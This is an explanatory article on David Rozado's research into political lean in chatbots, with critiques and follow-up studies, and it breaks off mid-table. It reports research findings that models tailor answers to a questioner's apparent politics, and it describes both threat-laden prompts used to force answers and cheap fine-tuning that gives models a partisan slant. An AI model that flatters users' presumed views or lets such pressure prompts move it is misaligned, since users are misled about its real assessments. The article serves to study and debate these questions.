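# David Rozado's studies of political preferences in large language models

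## What Rozado tested and what he found, 2022 to 2025

David Rozado is an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in Dunedin, New Zealand, who studies bias in text and in software that learns from it. Since December 2022 he has given chatbots political questionnaires, and nearly all of the chatbots have scored left of center.

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers build one in stages. They first train it on raw text, much of it from the web, which produces a base model. A base model mostly just continues documents. If given a question, it may produce more questions, because many web pages continue that way. The developer then trains it on chosen examples of prompts and good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),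 in which people rate the model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. These later stages produce a conversational model, which can follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are conversational models. Rozado reports a lean in models of this kind, but his results for base models are much less clear.

A political orientation test uses answers to political questions to place the taker on one or more scales. The best known is probably the Political Compass Test. Takers respond to statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people" by choosing one of four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They are then scored from −10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). "Left of center" means left of the test's own midpoint, which may differ from the average voter's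 position.

### ChatGPT, December 2022 to January 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within a week Rozado was testing it by typing quiz questions into the chat window by hand. *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* (Rozado, 2022), an article for the magazine *Reason*, gave the results of four quizzes: the Political Compass Test, the Political Spectrum Quiz, the World's Smallest Political Quiz and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz. ChatGPT scored left of center on all four. Its answers opposed the death penalty and favored a minimum wage, gay marriage, immigration, environmental regulation, higher taxes on the rich and lower military spending. When Rozado asked directly about its politics, it replied that it was neutral and unbiased.

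Rozado received the one-word answer "Disagree" to the statement about free markets. Rob Lownie, writing for UnHerd (2022), entered the same statement and got "Strongly disagree", followed by a justification. Both answers disagree with the statement but get different scores, an early hint of how noisy a single run can be.

About two weeks after the first round, Rozado repeated the four tests on an updated ChatGPT, and some scores had moved toward the center. He reported this shift on three of the four tests in his newsletter, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, but on two in his later journal paper. He suspected that OpenAI had adjusted the system and welcomed replies that now gave arguments for both sides.

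The third round contradicted that interpretation. *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (Rozado, 2023) reports 15 tests, 14 in English and one in Spanish, mostly on the version of January 9, 2023. ChatGPT scored left of center on 14 of the 15 and centrist on the other, the Nolan Test. The January version refused some of the Pew questions, so Rozado used answers from the December 15 version for that quiz. He posted all the questions and answers as a public dataset, *Responses of ChatGPT to 15 political orientation tests* (2023). He described the December rounds as preliminary.

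OpenAI changed the model between rounds, and Rozado used a different set of tests. He had no programmatic access to ChatGPT and could not run each test many times, so the December shift may reflect an adjustment by OpenAI or may be partly chance. The 15 tests were also not fully separate, since six came from one website, IDRlabs, and the Spanish test was that site's Political Coordinates Test in another language.

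*Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, published in October 2023, reran several of the quizzes and found a smaller lean. The Political Coordinates Test put ChatGPT only 2.8 percent right of center, and the Political Spectrum Quiz put it at center-left. On the Political Compass it was still fairly clearly left-libertarian. Rozado needed more models and many more runs to learn much about chatbots in general, since these results came from a single chatbot that its maker keeps updating.

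### Twenty-four models and eleven tests

Rozado ran the larger study between December 2023 and January 2024 and published it in *PLOS ONE* as *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024). He gave each of 24 conversational models 11 political orientation tests, ten times per test, for a total of 2,640 completed tests. The models came from companies in several countries and included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, Meta's Llama 2 series, the French Mistral series and Alibaba's Qwen. He chose them largely by their rank on a public leaderboard and left out near-duplicate versions. He chose most of the tests by their rank in Google's search results, and two, the Nolan Test and Eysenck's Political Test, for their academic background.

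A script handled each question in the same way:

1. It wrapped the question and its allowed answers in neutral wording, choosing at random from 18 opening phrases and 28 closing ones. A closing phrase might be "I select the answer:". The purpose was to push the model into picking an allowed answer (forced choice) without letting any one phrasing tilt the results.
2. It sent the question in a fresh chat, so that the model had no record of earlier questions or of its own earlier answers.
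3. It passed the reply to another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, for stance detection, which means deciding which allowed answer a free-text reply amounts to.
4. If the reply was invalid, because it refused the question or matched none of the allowed answers, the script tried again, up to ten times. After that it left the item blank. Three of the tests do not accept blanks, and there it filled in a random answer. This happened 105 times in 96,240 questions.

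The third step is open to some doubt because it used one LLM to judge the politics of others. Rozado checked it by rating 119 randomly chosen replies himself, and his ratings matched the LLM's in 93 percent of cases. That is good agreement, although he was the only human rater. Scattered errors at this rate would mostly make the scores less precise, and would create a political lean only if they tended to favor one side.

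Because of the retries, each score reflects only the model's valid answers. On average 11 percent of replies were invalid, but the rate ranged from under 1 percent for one version of Gemini to 31 percent for Claude Instant and 33 percent for GPT-4, mostly because those two models often replied that they had no political preferences. A user who asked GPT-4 the same question once would quite often have received a refusal.

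Repeated runs gave similar scores. For conversational models, the median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of a model's ten scores on a test as a percentage of their mean) was 6.7 percent. Rozado also reran the experiments with less randomness in the models' output, room for longer replies and no closing phrase. Invalid replies rose to an average of 20 percent, but the scores hardly changed.

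### The results, and one of them worked through

The table gives the main left–right results and those for the Political Compass's social axis. Each mean is over the 24 models, and the effect size is the mean's distance from the test's midpoint in standard deviations.

| Test and axis | Midpoint | Mean | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass, economic | 0 | −3.69 | 1.74 | −2.13 |
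| Political Compass, social | 0 | −4.19 | 1.63 | −2.57 |
| Political Spectrum Quiz, left–right | 0 | −3.19 | 1.57 | −2.03 |
| Eysenck, social democrat–conservative | 0 | −11.68 | 7.24 | −1.61 |
| Political Coordinates, left–right | 0 | −11.43 | 10.68 | −1.07 |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz, economic | 50 | 33.25 | 15.91 | −1.05 |

The tests use different scales, so only the effect sizes are roughly comparable from row to row, not the means. A negative score on the social axis of the Political Compass means libertarian, which Rozado counts as left of center.

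Take the first row. Rozado used a one-sample t-test, which compares the distance between an average and a fixed value with the amount by which such an average would vary by chance. With 24 models and a standard deviation of 1.74, the chance variation (the standard error) is 1.74 ÷ √24, or about 0.355. So

t = −3.69 ÷ (1.74 ÷ √24) = −3.69 ÷ 0.355 ≈ −10.4.

If models of this kind averaged zero, fewer than one in a billion samples would give a result this far from zero. The average score was about two standard deviations left of the midpoint (−3.69 ÷ 1.74 ≈ −2.1), an effect size that does not depend on the number of models tested. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 2 percent of such models would score to the right of the midpoint.

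That is strong evidence of a consistent direction, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the 24 models are independent pieces of evidence, which is not quite true. One of them, OpenHermes 2.5, is a retrained Mistral model. Rozado also suggests that other developers may have spread ChatGPT's preferences by fine-tuning their models on text it had written, though he doubts that this could account for every model in the sample. If the 24 models carried only as much information as six unrelated ones, with the same mean and spread, t would fall from −10.4 to about −5.2. That would still be hard to attribute to chance, so the evidence for a consistent direction holds, but the one-in-a-billion figure is unreliable.

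The other assumption is that zero is a meaningful midpoint. The Political Compass's creators chose where to put zero, so a score of −3.69 does not place a model 3.69 points to the left of the average American or New Zealander. However, when Rozado filled in the tests with random answers, the scores came out near the center. Neither choosing at random nor being forced to choose among the allowed answers would therefore produce a left-leaning score by itself.

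Several quizzes report agreement with parties or ideologies instead of a position on an axis. On the American edition of the iSideWith quiz, the models agreed significantly more with the Democratic and Green parties than with the Republican and Libertarian parties. On the British edition, they agreed more with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists. The differences were large, with party accounting for 82 percent of the variation in the American agreement scores and 89 percent in the British ones. On the 8 Values Test, the models favored equality, internationalism, liberty and progress over markets, nation, authority and tradition.

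The Ideologies Test separated the categories less sharply. Agreement with the hard right differed significantly from agreement with each of the other three groups, and progressivism differed from right-liberalism, but left-liberalism and right-liberalism were not significantly apart. That looks more like distance from the hard right than like closeness to the left. The Political Spectrum Quiz also has an authoritarian–libertarian axis, and there the average did not differ significantly from zero. (Readers who check Eysenck's test in the journal will find a mean of 3.61 on its second axis, tender-minded to tough-minded. Rozado's preprint has 35.61, the only one of the two figures that fits the printed confidence interval.)

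### The Nolan Test

Most of the models came out as centrists on the Nolan Test, which scores economic and personal issues separately. Their average economic score did not differ significantly from the midpoint, and their average personal score was slightly liberal, at 57.35 where 50 is neutral. Rozado calls this result a substantial outlier and does not explain it. The Nolan Test had also been the only exception among the 15 tests he gave ChatGPT a year earlier.

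The World's Smallest Political Quiz also has an economic and a personal axis, each with a neutral point of 50. The same 24 models averaged 33.25 on economics and 70.79 on personal issues, and most fell in the region that the quiz labels progressive. The two quizzes are designed to measure nearly the same two things, yet they produced different classifications of the same models. The difference most likely comes from the particular questions, which is a reason not to read much into how far left any single score falls. Rozado similarly writes that, given the disparity, the validity and reliability of the tests need more work.

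Rozado does not think that it undoes the general finding, and his argument is good. He used 11 quizzes with different scales and, in many cases, different authors, including party-matching quizzes for two countries. He also tested models from competing companies, so the finding does not depend on a single quiz or chatbot that could be dismissed as badly made. He varied the wording at random, and repeated runs still gave similar scores. Unlike random answers, the models' answers mostly landed away from the center. An objector would have to find a fault that skews results in the same direction across nearly all of these tests and all of these developers, without moving random answers from the center. The number of tests counts for a little less than it seems to, since four come from IDRlabs and two are editions of iSideWith. A stronger objection, which Rozado accepts as fair, is that all 11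 force a choice that ordinary users seldom ask for.

Rozado writes that his results are not evidence that any of the companies set out to give its models a political lean.

### Updates in 2025

Rozado has kept testing newer models and publishing the results in his newsletter. In January 2025, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined three of the quizzes with three other methods that do not depend on forced choice. Later that month he compared OpenAI's o1 series, which spends extra computation on reasoning before answering, with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on political orientation tests. The next day he reported that the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek show political preferences similar to those of their American counterparts. If that holds, the pattern is not limited to companies in California, though DeepSeek's models may have learned from much the same text.

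In April 2025 he ran four popular tests on the leading models. In the *Bangkok Post* column *LLMs are left-leaning models*, Hein (2025) lists them as Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Rozado found that the models still leaned left of center, with Grok 3 closer to the center on average than the rest. Hein reports that Grok 3 was the nearest to the center on three of the four tests and slightly more conservative on Eysenck's. All five developers have since replaced these models, so the April scores don't describe the chatbots people use now.

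## Whether the tests measure a chatbot's politics

A chatbot's quiz score could be consistent and still be a poor guide to its ordinary conversations, where users rarely make it choose one of four answers. The best-known version of this objection concerns the Political Compass Test. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 earlier papers that had given LLMs this test, including Rozado's work. Ten of the 12 used prompts meant to force a choice, and none had conclusively shown that its results would hold if the wording changed. Röttger and colleagues then ran their own experiments with the test's 62 statements on up to ten models, removing the randomness from the models' output.

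### Forced choice and wording

They began by listing the four allowed answers without requiring the models to choose one. Zephyr, an open model built on Mistral, and three of the four OpenAI models gave no valid answers. The fourth OpenAI model gave one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to only 76 percent of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not hold opinions, 63 argued both sides and only six refused to respond. Most of the replies that a forced-choice test discards are therefore the kind one would expect from a neutral chatbot.

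The researchers next added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying once the threats appeared, and the two GPT-4 versions gave almost no valid answers under any of the prompts.

"Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?" reports a test in which GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B answered the whole questionnaire ten times, each time with a slightly different opening question. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" each statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. A similar change moved GPT-3.5 from −1.5 to −3.2 on economics and from −1.9 to −4.4 on social issues. Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the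 same chart in 2020. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across wordings on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

In the last experiment, the same two models wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its own prose, and Mistral did the same with 23. About two thirds of the changes on economic statements were toward the right. No statement went from disagreement to agreement, so part of the shift may reflect a general tendency to disagree in long answers rather than a different ideology. On about a third of the statements, the multiple-choice answer was a poor predictor of what the model would write.

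Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a related complaint in 2023, in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*. Their target was a paper by Fabio Motoki and colleagues, not Rozado's work. They asked ChatGPT for its opinion on the same 62 statements, and GPT-4 declined to give one in 84 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 53 percent. When they insisted on a multiple-choice answer, each model answered directly about 80 percent of the time. (Röttger and colleagues got almost nothing out of GPT-4 with their own forcing prompts, which shows how much depends on the exact prompt and version.)

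Some of their criticisms do not apply to Rozado's 24-model study. Motoki and colleagues had tested an older model that ChatGPT did not use and had put dozens of questions into one prompt, whereas Rozado tested conversational models and asked each question in a fresh chat. The criticism of forced choice does apply, and it still matters for newer models. In tests for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes.

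### Rozado's replies

Rozado answered the "spinning arrow" charge in his 2024 paper. He varied the wording at random, yet scores differed between retakes by a median of only 8 percent, counting both base and conversational models. He argued that the results were stable because they leaned the same way across retakes, models and tests.

The 8 percent figure does not settle the wording question, because of how he varied the wording. Röttger and colleagues kept one wording for a whole test. Rozado drew a new pair of opening and closing phrases for each statement, so every one of his runs mixed many wordings and their effects largely canceled out. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Mistral's 2.4-point spread over ten wordings suggests that a fixed wording typically shifts the economic score by about 0.8 points. Roughly 20 statements count toward that score. If each has its own randomly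 chosen wording, the typical shift in the total is only

0.8 ÷ √20 ≈ 0.2 points.

Eight percent of the models' average economic score of −3.69 is about 0.3 points. Rozado's retakes could therefore look this steady even if his models were as sensitive to wording as Mistral was. Mixing the wordings improves his averages, because no single phrase determines them. Rerunning the tests without closing phrases hardly changed the scores, which is more direct evidence of stability. But to measure sensitivity to wording, he would have had to use a single phrase throughout each test and compare the results between phrases.

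The wording objection casts more doubt on comparisons of how far left two models are than on Rozado's finding that they score left at all. When Röttger and colleagues reworded the prompts for two models, both stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

Rozado also responded to the concern that LLMs favor certain answer positions, such as "Option A". He said that his tests probably order their answers in different ways and that random answers land near the center. But the random-answer result does not rule out a consistent habit, such as disagreeing with most statements.

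In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) code agreement as the right-wing answer to 36 of the Political Compass statements and the left-wing answer to 20, so a habit of disagreeing would move a chatbot's score to the left. On their scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), a chatbot that answered "disagree" to everything would score (20 − 36) ÷ 62, or about −0.26, and one that always answered "strongly disagree" would score about −0.52. Five of the six models they tested scored between −1.10 and −1.23, too far left for such a habit to explain. The sixth, Llama 4 Maverick, scored −0.42, which could result from disagreeing by habit.

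Rozado largely accepted the criticism of forced choice, calling the concern "more valid" and recommending that researchers study what models write in open-ended answers. Others have cited his results to justify continuing to use quizzes. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the agreement he found across tests as a reason to use only the Political Compass, but limits its conclusions to positions on that test.

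### Who the model thinks is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel's main experiment raises the separate problem of sycophancy. LLMs often adapt their answers to what the user seems to believe. A model given a political questionnaire might infer that a researcher is asking and adapt its answers to the views a researcher probably holds.

In April 2026 researchers gave six models the Political Compass, Pew's typology quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's American surveys. For the survey questions, they measured whether each model's answers were closer to those of actual Democrats or Republicans. All six leaned left on all three. The researchers then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 most partisan survey questions, changing only a sentence at the start, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In a follow-up on 30 of the questions, they asked the models which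 answer the questioner wanted to hear.

| Person asking | Survey questions answered more like Democrats (range over six models) | Model thinks the person wants the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

On the Political Compass, five of the six models crossed to the right of center for the conservative. GPT-5, for example, went from −1.07 to +0.47. By the researchers' distance measure, the shift for the conservative was about eight times the shift for the progressive.

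This is strong evidence that a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that the usual left lean is partly an accommodation to an imagined researcher who expects left-leaning answers, but the evidence for this is weaker. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, but the models placed this person's politics at 3.9, almost exactly the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Specifying that the questioner was a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved the answers by an average of at most 0.035 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly to please academics, a retiree with a mailed survey should have received noticeably different answers. A model asked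 what the questioner wants to hear may also just name the answer it would have given anyway.

They also point out that the models furthest left at the start moved furthest right for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80). With only six models, that correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, and it would also appear if the sentence moved every model toward a similar position. Some models may have treated the sentence as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift, but not all of it.

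The result applies directly to Rozado's method, since the Political Compass and the Pew quiz are both among his 11 tests. He varied the phrasing around each question but not the identity of the person asking, so his scores describe how models answer an unidentified questioner. Törnberg and Schimmel dispute that the score is a fixed trait that would carry over to a user whose politics the model knows, but they do not dispute that models lean left when the questioner is unidentified.

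In ordinary use the adjustment may be much smaller. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts election questions just before the 2026 midterms, with memory of earlier chats switched on and off. In preliminary results, memory moved the answers toward the user's side by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The effect was probably so small in large part because these users did not state their party in their questions.

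### Measuring what models write

In October 2024, Rozado followed his own advice and published a study of the policy recommendations that models wrote for the European Union and the United Kingdom, and of their texts about European political leaders. Both the recommendations and the texts leaned left. In January 2025, he applied similar methods to the United States with 20 conversational models. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, such as immigration and Social Security, and 15 texts about each of 290 public figures.

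He first compared the wording of all this text with speeches in Congress from 2010 to 2022. To find partisan language, he scored every two-word phrase by how unevenly the parties used it:

χ² = (ad − bc)² ÷ [(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

where a and b are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and c and d are their totals for all other phrases. He dropped phrases that were rare in *The New York Times*, along with the 100 most common ones, and kept the 1,000 most partisan for each party. Democrats favored phrases like "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and Republicans "balanced budget" and "southern border". He then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical and grows as they differ:

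slant = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans).

A negative number means the model's language is closer to that of Democrats, and all 20 models had negative numbers. Rozado checked the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and its scores correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political bias from the company AllSides. This is good evidence that the measure can put texts in roughly the right order from left to right, but it does not show that zero is neutral. Rozado points out that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, in which case ordinary prose would score as Democratic.

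Rozado had an OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, label each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Every conversational model produced mostly left-leaning recommendations. The same labeler rated the texts about public figures as negative, neutral or positive, and the models tended to write more positively about figures on the left. The ratings of public figures have no obvious baseline, because politicians differ in their records as well as their parties, and an account of one can be more flattering than an equally factual account of another.

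The larger problem with both measures is that one LLM judges the politics of others, and Rozado reports no human check of its labels. If the labeler shares their lean, it could mistake left-wing recommendations for centrist ones, and the measured lean would be too small. The error could also go the other way. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. Röttger and colleagues also used an LLM labeler, but they compared its labels with human ones on 200 replies and found at least 99 percent agreement. Their labeler had an easier task, though, because it only had to decide whether a text agreed with a given statement.

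For the last of his four measures, Rozado gave each model three orientation tests (the Political Compass, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test) ten times each. The conversational models again averaged left of center, and the earlier objections apply here too.

All four measures point left, which is stronger evidence than another round of quizzes would be. But the measures are not fully independent, because three of them use the same generated texts and two use the same labeler.

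### What the ranking can show

To combine the four measures, Rozado converted each result to a standardized score, z = (x − μ) ÷ σ, where x is the model's result, μ is the average result and σ is the standard deviation. He then ranked the models by their average score across the four measures. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b ranked as the least slanted, followed by xAI's Grok Beta. GPT-4o was 17th, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash were last.

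Standardizing lets him average measures that have different units, but it discards the midpoint. Three models that score −4, −3 and −2 on a test, all left of center, get standardized scores of −1, 0 and +1. Three models that score −1, 0 and +1, balanced around the center, get the same standardized scores. A standardized score of zero therefore means average for the group, not neutral. The evidence that even the top-ranked models lean left has to come from the separate measures. Rozado adds that a different mixture of methods might produce a different ranking.

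The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models on 30 contested topics and asked Americans to judge them for bias without seeing the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments by 10,007 people. As Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, readers saw pairs of answers and said which was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and in which direction.

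*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. The study used neither forced-choice questions nor LLM labelers, so it is probably the best support for Rozado's general finding from outside his own work. However, it measures perception, and Hall acknowledges that readers may see slant in a factually correct answer.

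The order of the companies was very different from Rozado's. OpenAI's models seemed furthest left, xAI's second, and Google's least slanted. Hall then reported a later run, on models available by late summer 2025, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. This time readers put Grok furthest left.

| Study | Grok | Google's Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado, January 2025, four methods | Grok Beta second least slanted of 20 | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash the two most slanted |
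| Rozado, April 2025, four quizzes | Grok 3 closest to the center on average | Gemini 2.5 Pro left of center |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, May 2025 | xAI second furthest left of eight companies | Google least slanted |
| Same team, late summer 2025 | Grok furthest left | The only major model not noticeably left-leaning |

Differences between versions explain some of this. Rozado's January ranking used Gemini 1.5, while the readers' results for Google included an early Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose average slant was close to zero. Grok also changed. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarizes a *New York Times* test in which, by July 11, 2025, updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. This mostly rightward shift should have made Grok seem less left-wing by late summer,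 but readers moved it from second place to first. Rozado's April quizzes and the readers' May results are also only a month apart.

The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. A model can choose moderate answers on a quiz and still write an essay that readers find one-sided, and a phrase count or an LLM labeler may miss what those readers notice. Hall reports that LLMs' ratings of slant often differ from people's. A 2026 *Washington Post* test, summarized in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, also found that Grok leaned left more often than not and that Gemini was the most balanced. Chatbots lean left on average under all of these methods, but whether Grok is among the least or the most slanted depends on the version and on who or what judges it.

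## Whether fine-tuning causes the lean

Rozado has shown that fine-tuning can shift a model's political preferences, but his papers leave open whether it caused the leftward lean of commercial chatbots.

### RightWingGPT and its successors

In February 2023 Rozado retrained davinci, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, to give conservative answers, and half-jokingly named it RightWingGPT. In a newsletter post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT*, he described it as roughly a mirror image of ChatGPT. He meant it to be socially conservative and patriotic, to favor low taxes and a strong military, and to be willing to give up some civil liberties for protection from crime and terrorism.

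He began with 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests. He added several hundred longer answers, drawing partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. His newsletter, as quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, gives the number as 489, but *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, gives 224. He then used another OpenAI model to reword this material until he had 5,282 pairs of prompts and answers. The computing for the whole project, including trials and testing, cost less than $300.

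RightWingGPT consistently scored right of center on tests that Rozado had kept out of the training data. Holding out those tests was sensible, but political quizzes ask about many of the same issues, so the model had in effect trained on similar questions. Rozado also let some people talk with the model in a private demonstration, and all of them agreed that it leaned right. But he chose those people himself, and they did not compare it with another model in a blind test.

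For the 2024 study, Rozado fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo to make three new models, going through the training data twice for each. The data consisted of short texts, which he measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model | Main human-written sources | Pieces of text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
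| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

Rozado also had gpt-3.5-turbo write answers in the intended political style to add to each set. For DepolarizingGPT, that style combined left- and right-leaning perspectives, following the principles of McIntosh and the institute. On the tests, LeftWingGPT moved left, RightWingGPT moved right and DepolarizingGPT scored closer to the center on average. A public website offers answers from all three.

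The effect extended beyond quizzes to free writing. When Rozado applied his 2025 measures to the two partisan models, their policy recommendations and their texts about public figures mostly matched their intended politics. LeftWingGPT also strongly favored phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, but RightWingGPT favored Republican phrases only slightly.

Rozado's 2024 paper gives no price for these models, but an estimate is possible. Willison (2023), in *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages*, reports that a developer paid $83.20 to train the same model on 10,399,747 tokens, or $8 per million. One training run for RightWingGPT would then have cost about

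6.8 million tokens × 2 passes × $8 per million ≈ $109.

The same calculation gives about $122 for LeftWingGPT. *How Chatbots became Political*, a *New York Times* essay (Mowshowitz, 2024), puts the total cost of training both models at about $2,000 but gives no breakdown. Trial runs and machine-written training text could account for the difference, and a hobbyist could afford even the higher figure.

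Other researchers have moved open models in the same way. In *PoliTune* (2024), Ahmed Agiza, Mohamed Mostagir and Sherief Reda trained models on pairs of answers, one to imitate and one to avoid. For the right-leaning version, they had a Llama model write the answers to avoid, in line with the Democratic Party's views. A Mistral model trained this way moved right on the Political Compass and in GPT-4's ratings of its statements. Reda said in Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) that the team could push models left as well. These results leave little doubt that a small amount of chosen data can move a model in either direction, but they don't show whether fine-tuning produced the lean in ChatGPT or Gemini.

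### Base models near the center

The argument that fine-tuning produced the lean starts from the base models. If they are politically neutral and the conversational models built on them are not, the later training must have caused the difference. Rozado gave his 11 tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and they mostly scored close to the center.

The trouble is that base models are very bad at taking tests. Rozado's own checks show how much worse their data was:

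| | 24 conversational models | 5 base models |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid replies, average | 11% | 42% |
| Invalid replies without a closing phrase such as "I select the answer:" | 20% | 60% |
| Agreement between the LLM labeler and Rozado's own ratings | 93% | 56% |
| Median variation between retakes | 6.7% | 18.3% |

Most of the base models' scores were also indistinguishable from those of random answers, but a model with a political lean can score that way too. Suppose a base model addresses only one question in ten, choosing the left-wing answer 80 percent of the time when it does, and picks at random on the rest. It will choose the left-wing answer 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 50 = 53 percent of the time, which would put it near the center on a quiz.

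Rozado points out that a model can score near the center either by giving moderate answers throughout, as DepolarizingGPT seems to, or by giving answers from both sides that cancel out, as the base models seem to. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gives examples of such canceling from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which she had complete 84 sentence openings. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". An average near zero therefore does not mean that a base model writes neutrally.

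Rozado calls his base-model results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive". He adds that the lean could come from the pretraining text and appear only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning were politically neutral. He denies that the study shows deliberate bias, and thinks any lean from the later stages of training may be "an unintentional byproduct of annotators' instructions or dominant cultural norms".

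Many readers first learned of the base-model finding without this caution. In a March 2024 essay based on a preprint of Rozado's study, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, stated as fact that during base training "most models land close to the political center on both axes". He did not mention the incoherent replies or the resemblance to random answers. He attributed the centrism to the breadth of the training data, and the larger political differences to fine-tuning, where individual workers have more influence. He thought the companies reward answers that they expect people to find inoffensive and had mostly failed at finer steering, but he did not accuse them of a plot.

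The claim then spread in this simpler form. Jabberwocking's *Commercial chatbots lean to the left* shared the newspaper's charts and called the base models "pretty centrist". A writer for The Western Journal repeated the passage on base models and took the study to suggest that chatbots could not be trained to be more conservative than left-wing, which RightWingGPT contradicts. Coverage of the study itself was often more careful. The Decoder and The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, both reported that Rozado could not determine the cause and included his point about deliberate bias.

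### The 2025 base-model results

Rozado's January 2025 study made it look less likely that base models are politically neutral. He tested six of them, and this time his quiz prompts began with several neutral questions and answers as examples. The models again scored near the center on the quizzes, but they leaned slightly left on the three measures of free writing. Their vocabulary was a little closer to that of Democrats, their policy recommendations were mostly left-leaning, and they wrote somewhat more favorably about figures on the left. In the combined ranking, every base model was less slanted than the least slanted conversational model.

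Rozado offers two interpretations. Later training may amplify a mild lean already present in the base models. Alternatively, later training may be neutral, and the base models may seem milder only because their incoherent text hides part of their lean.

The finding that base models lean left at all depends on where zero lies on each measure, and ordinary prose may itself score as slightly Democratic. Moving zero would not change the gap between base and conversational models, since both groups would shift equally, but incoherent writing could exaggerate that gap. Looking directly at the training data avoids both problems.

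### Political content in the training data

Few companies publish their training data, but some research groups do. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the data behind the open models OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They had two LLMs classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. OLMo 3 is the most informative case because its developers released the data for every main stage. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, using direct preference optimization (DPO).

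| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
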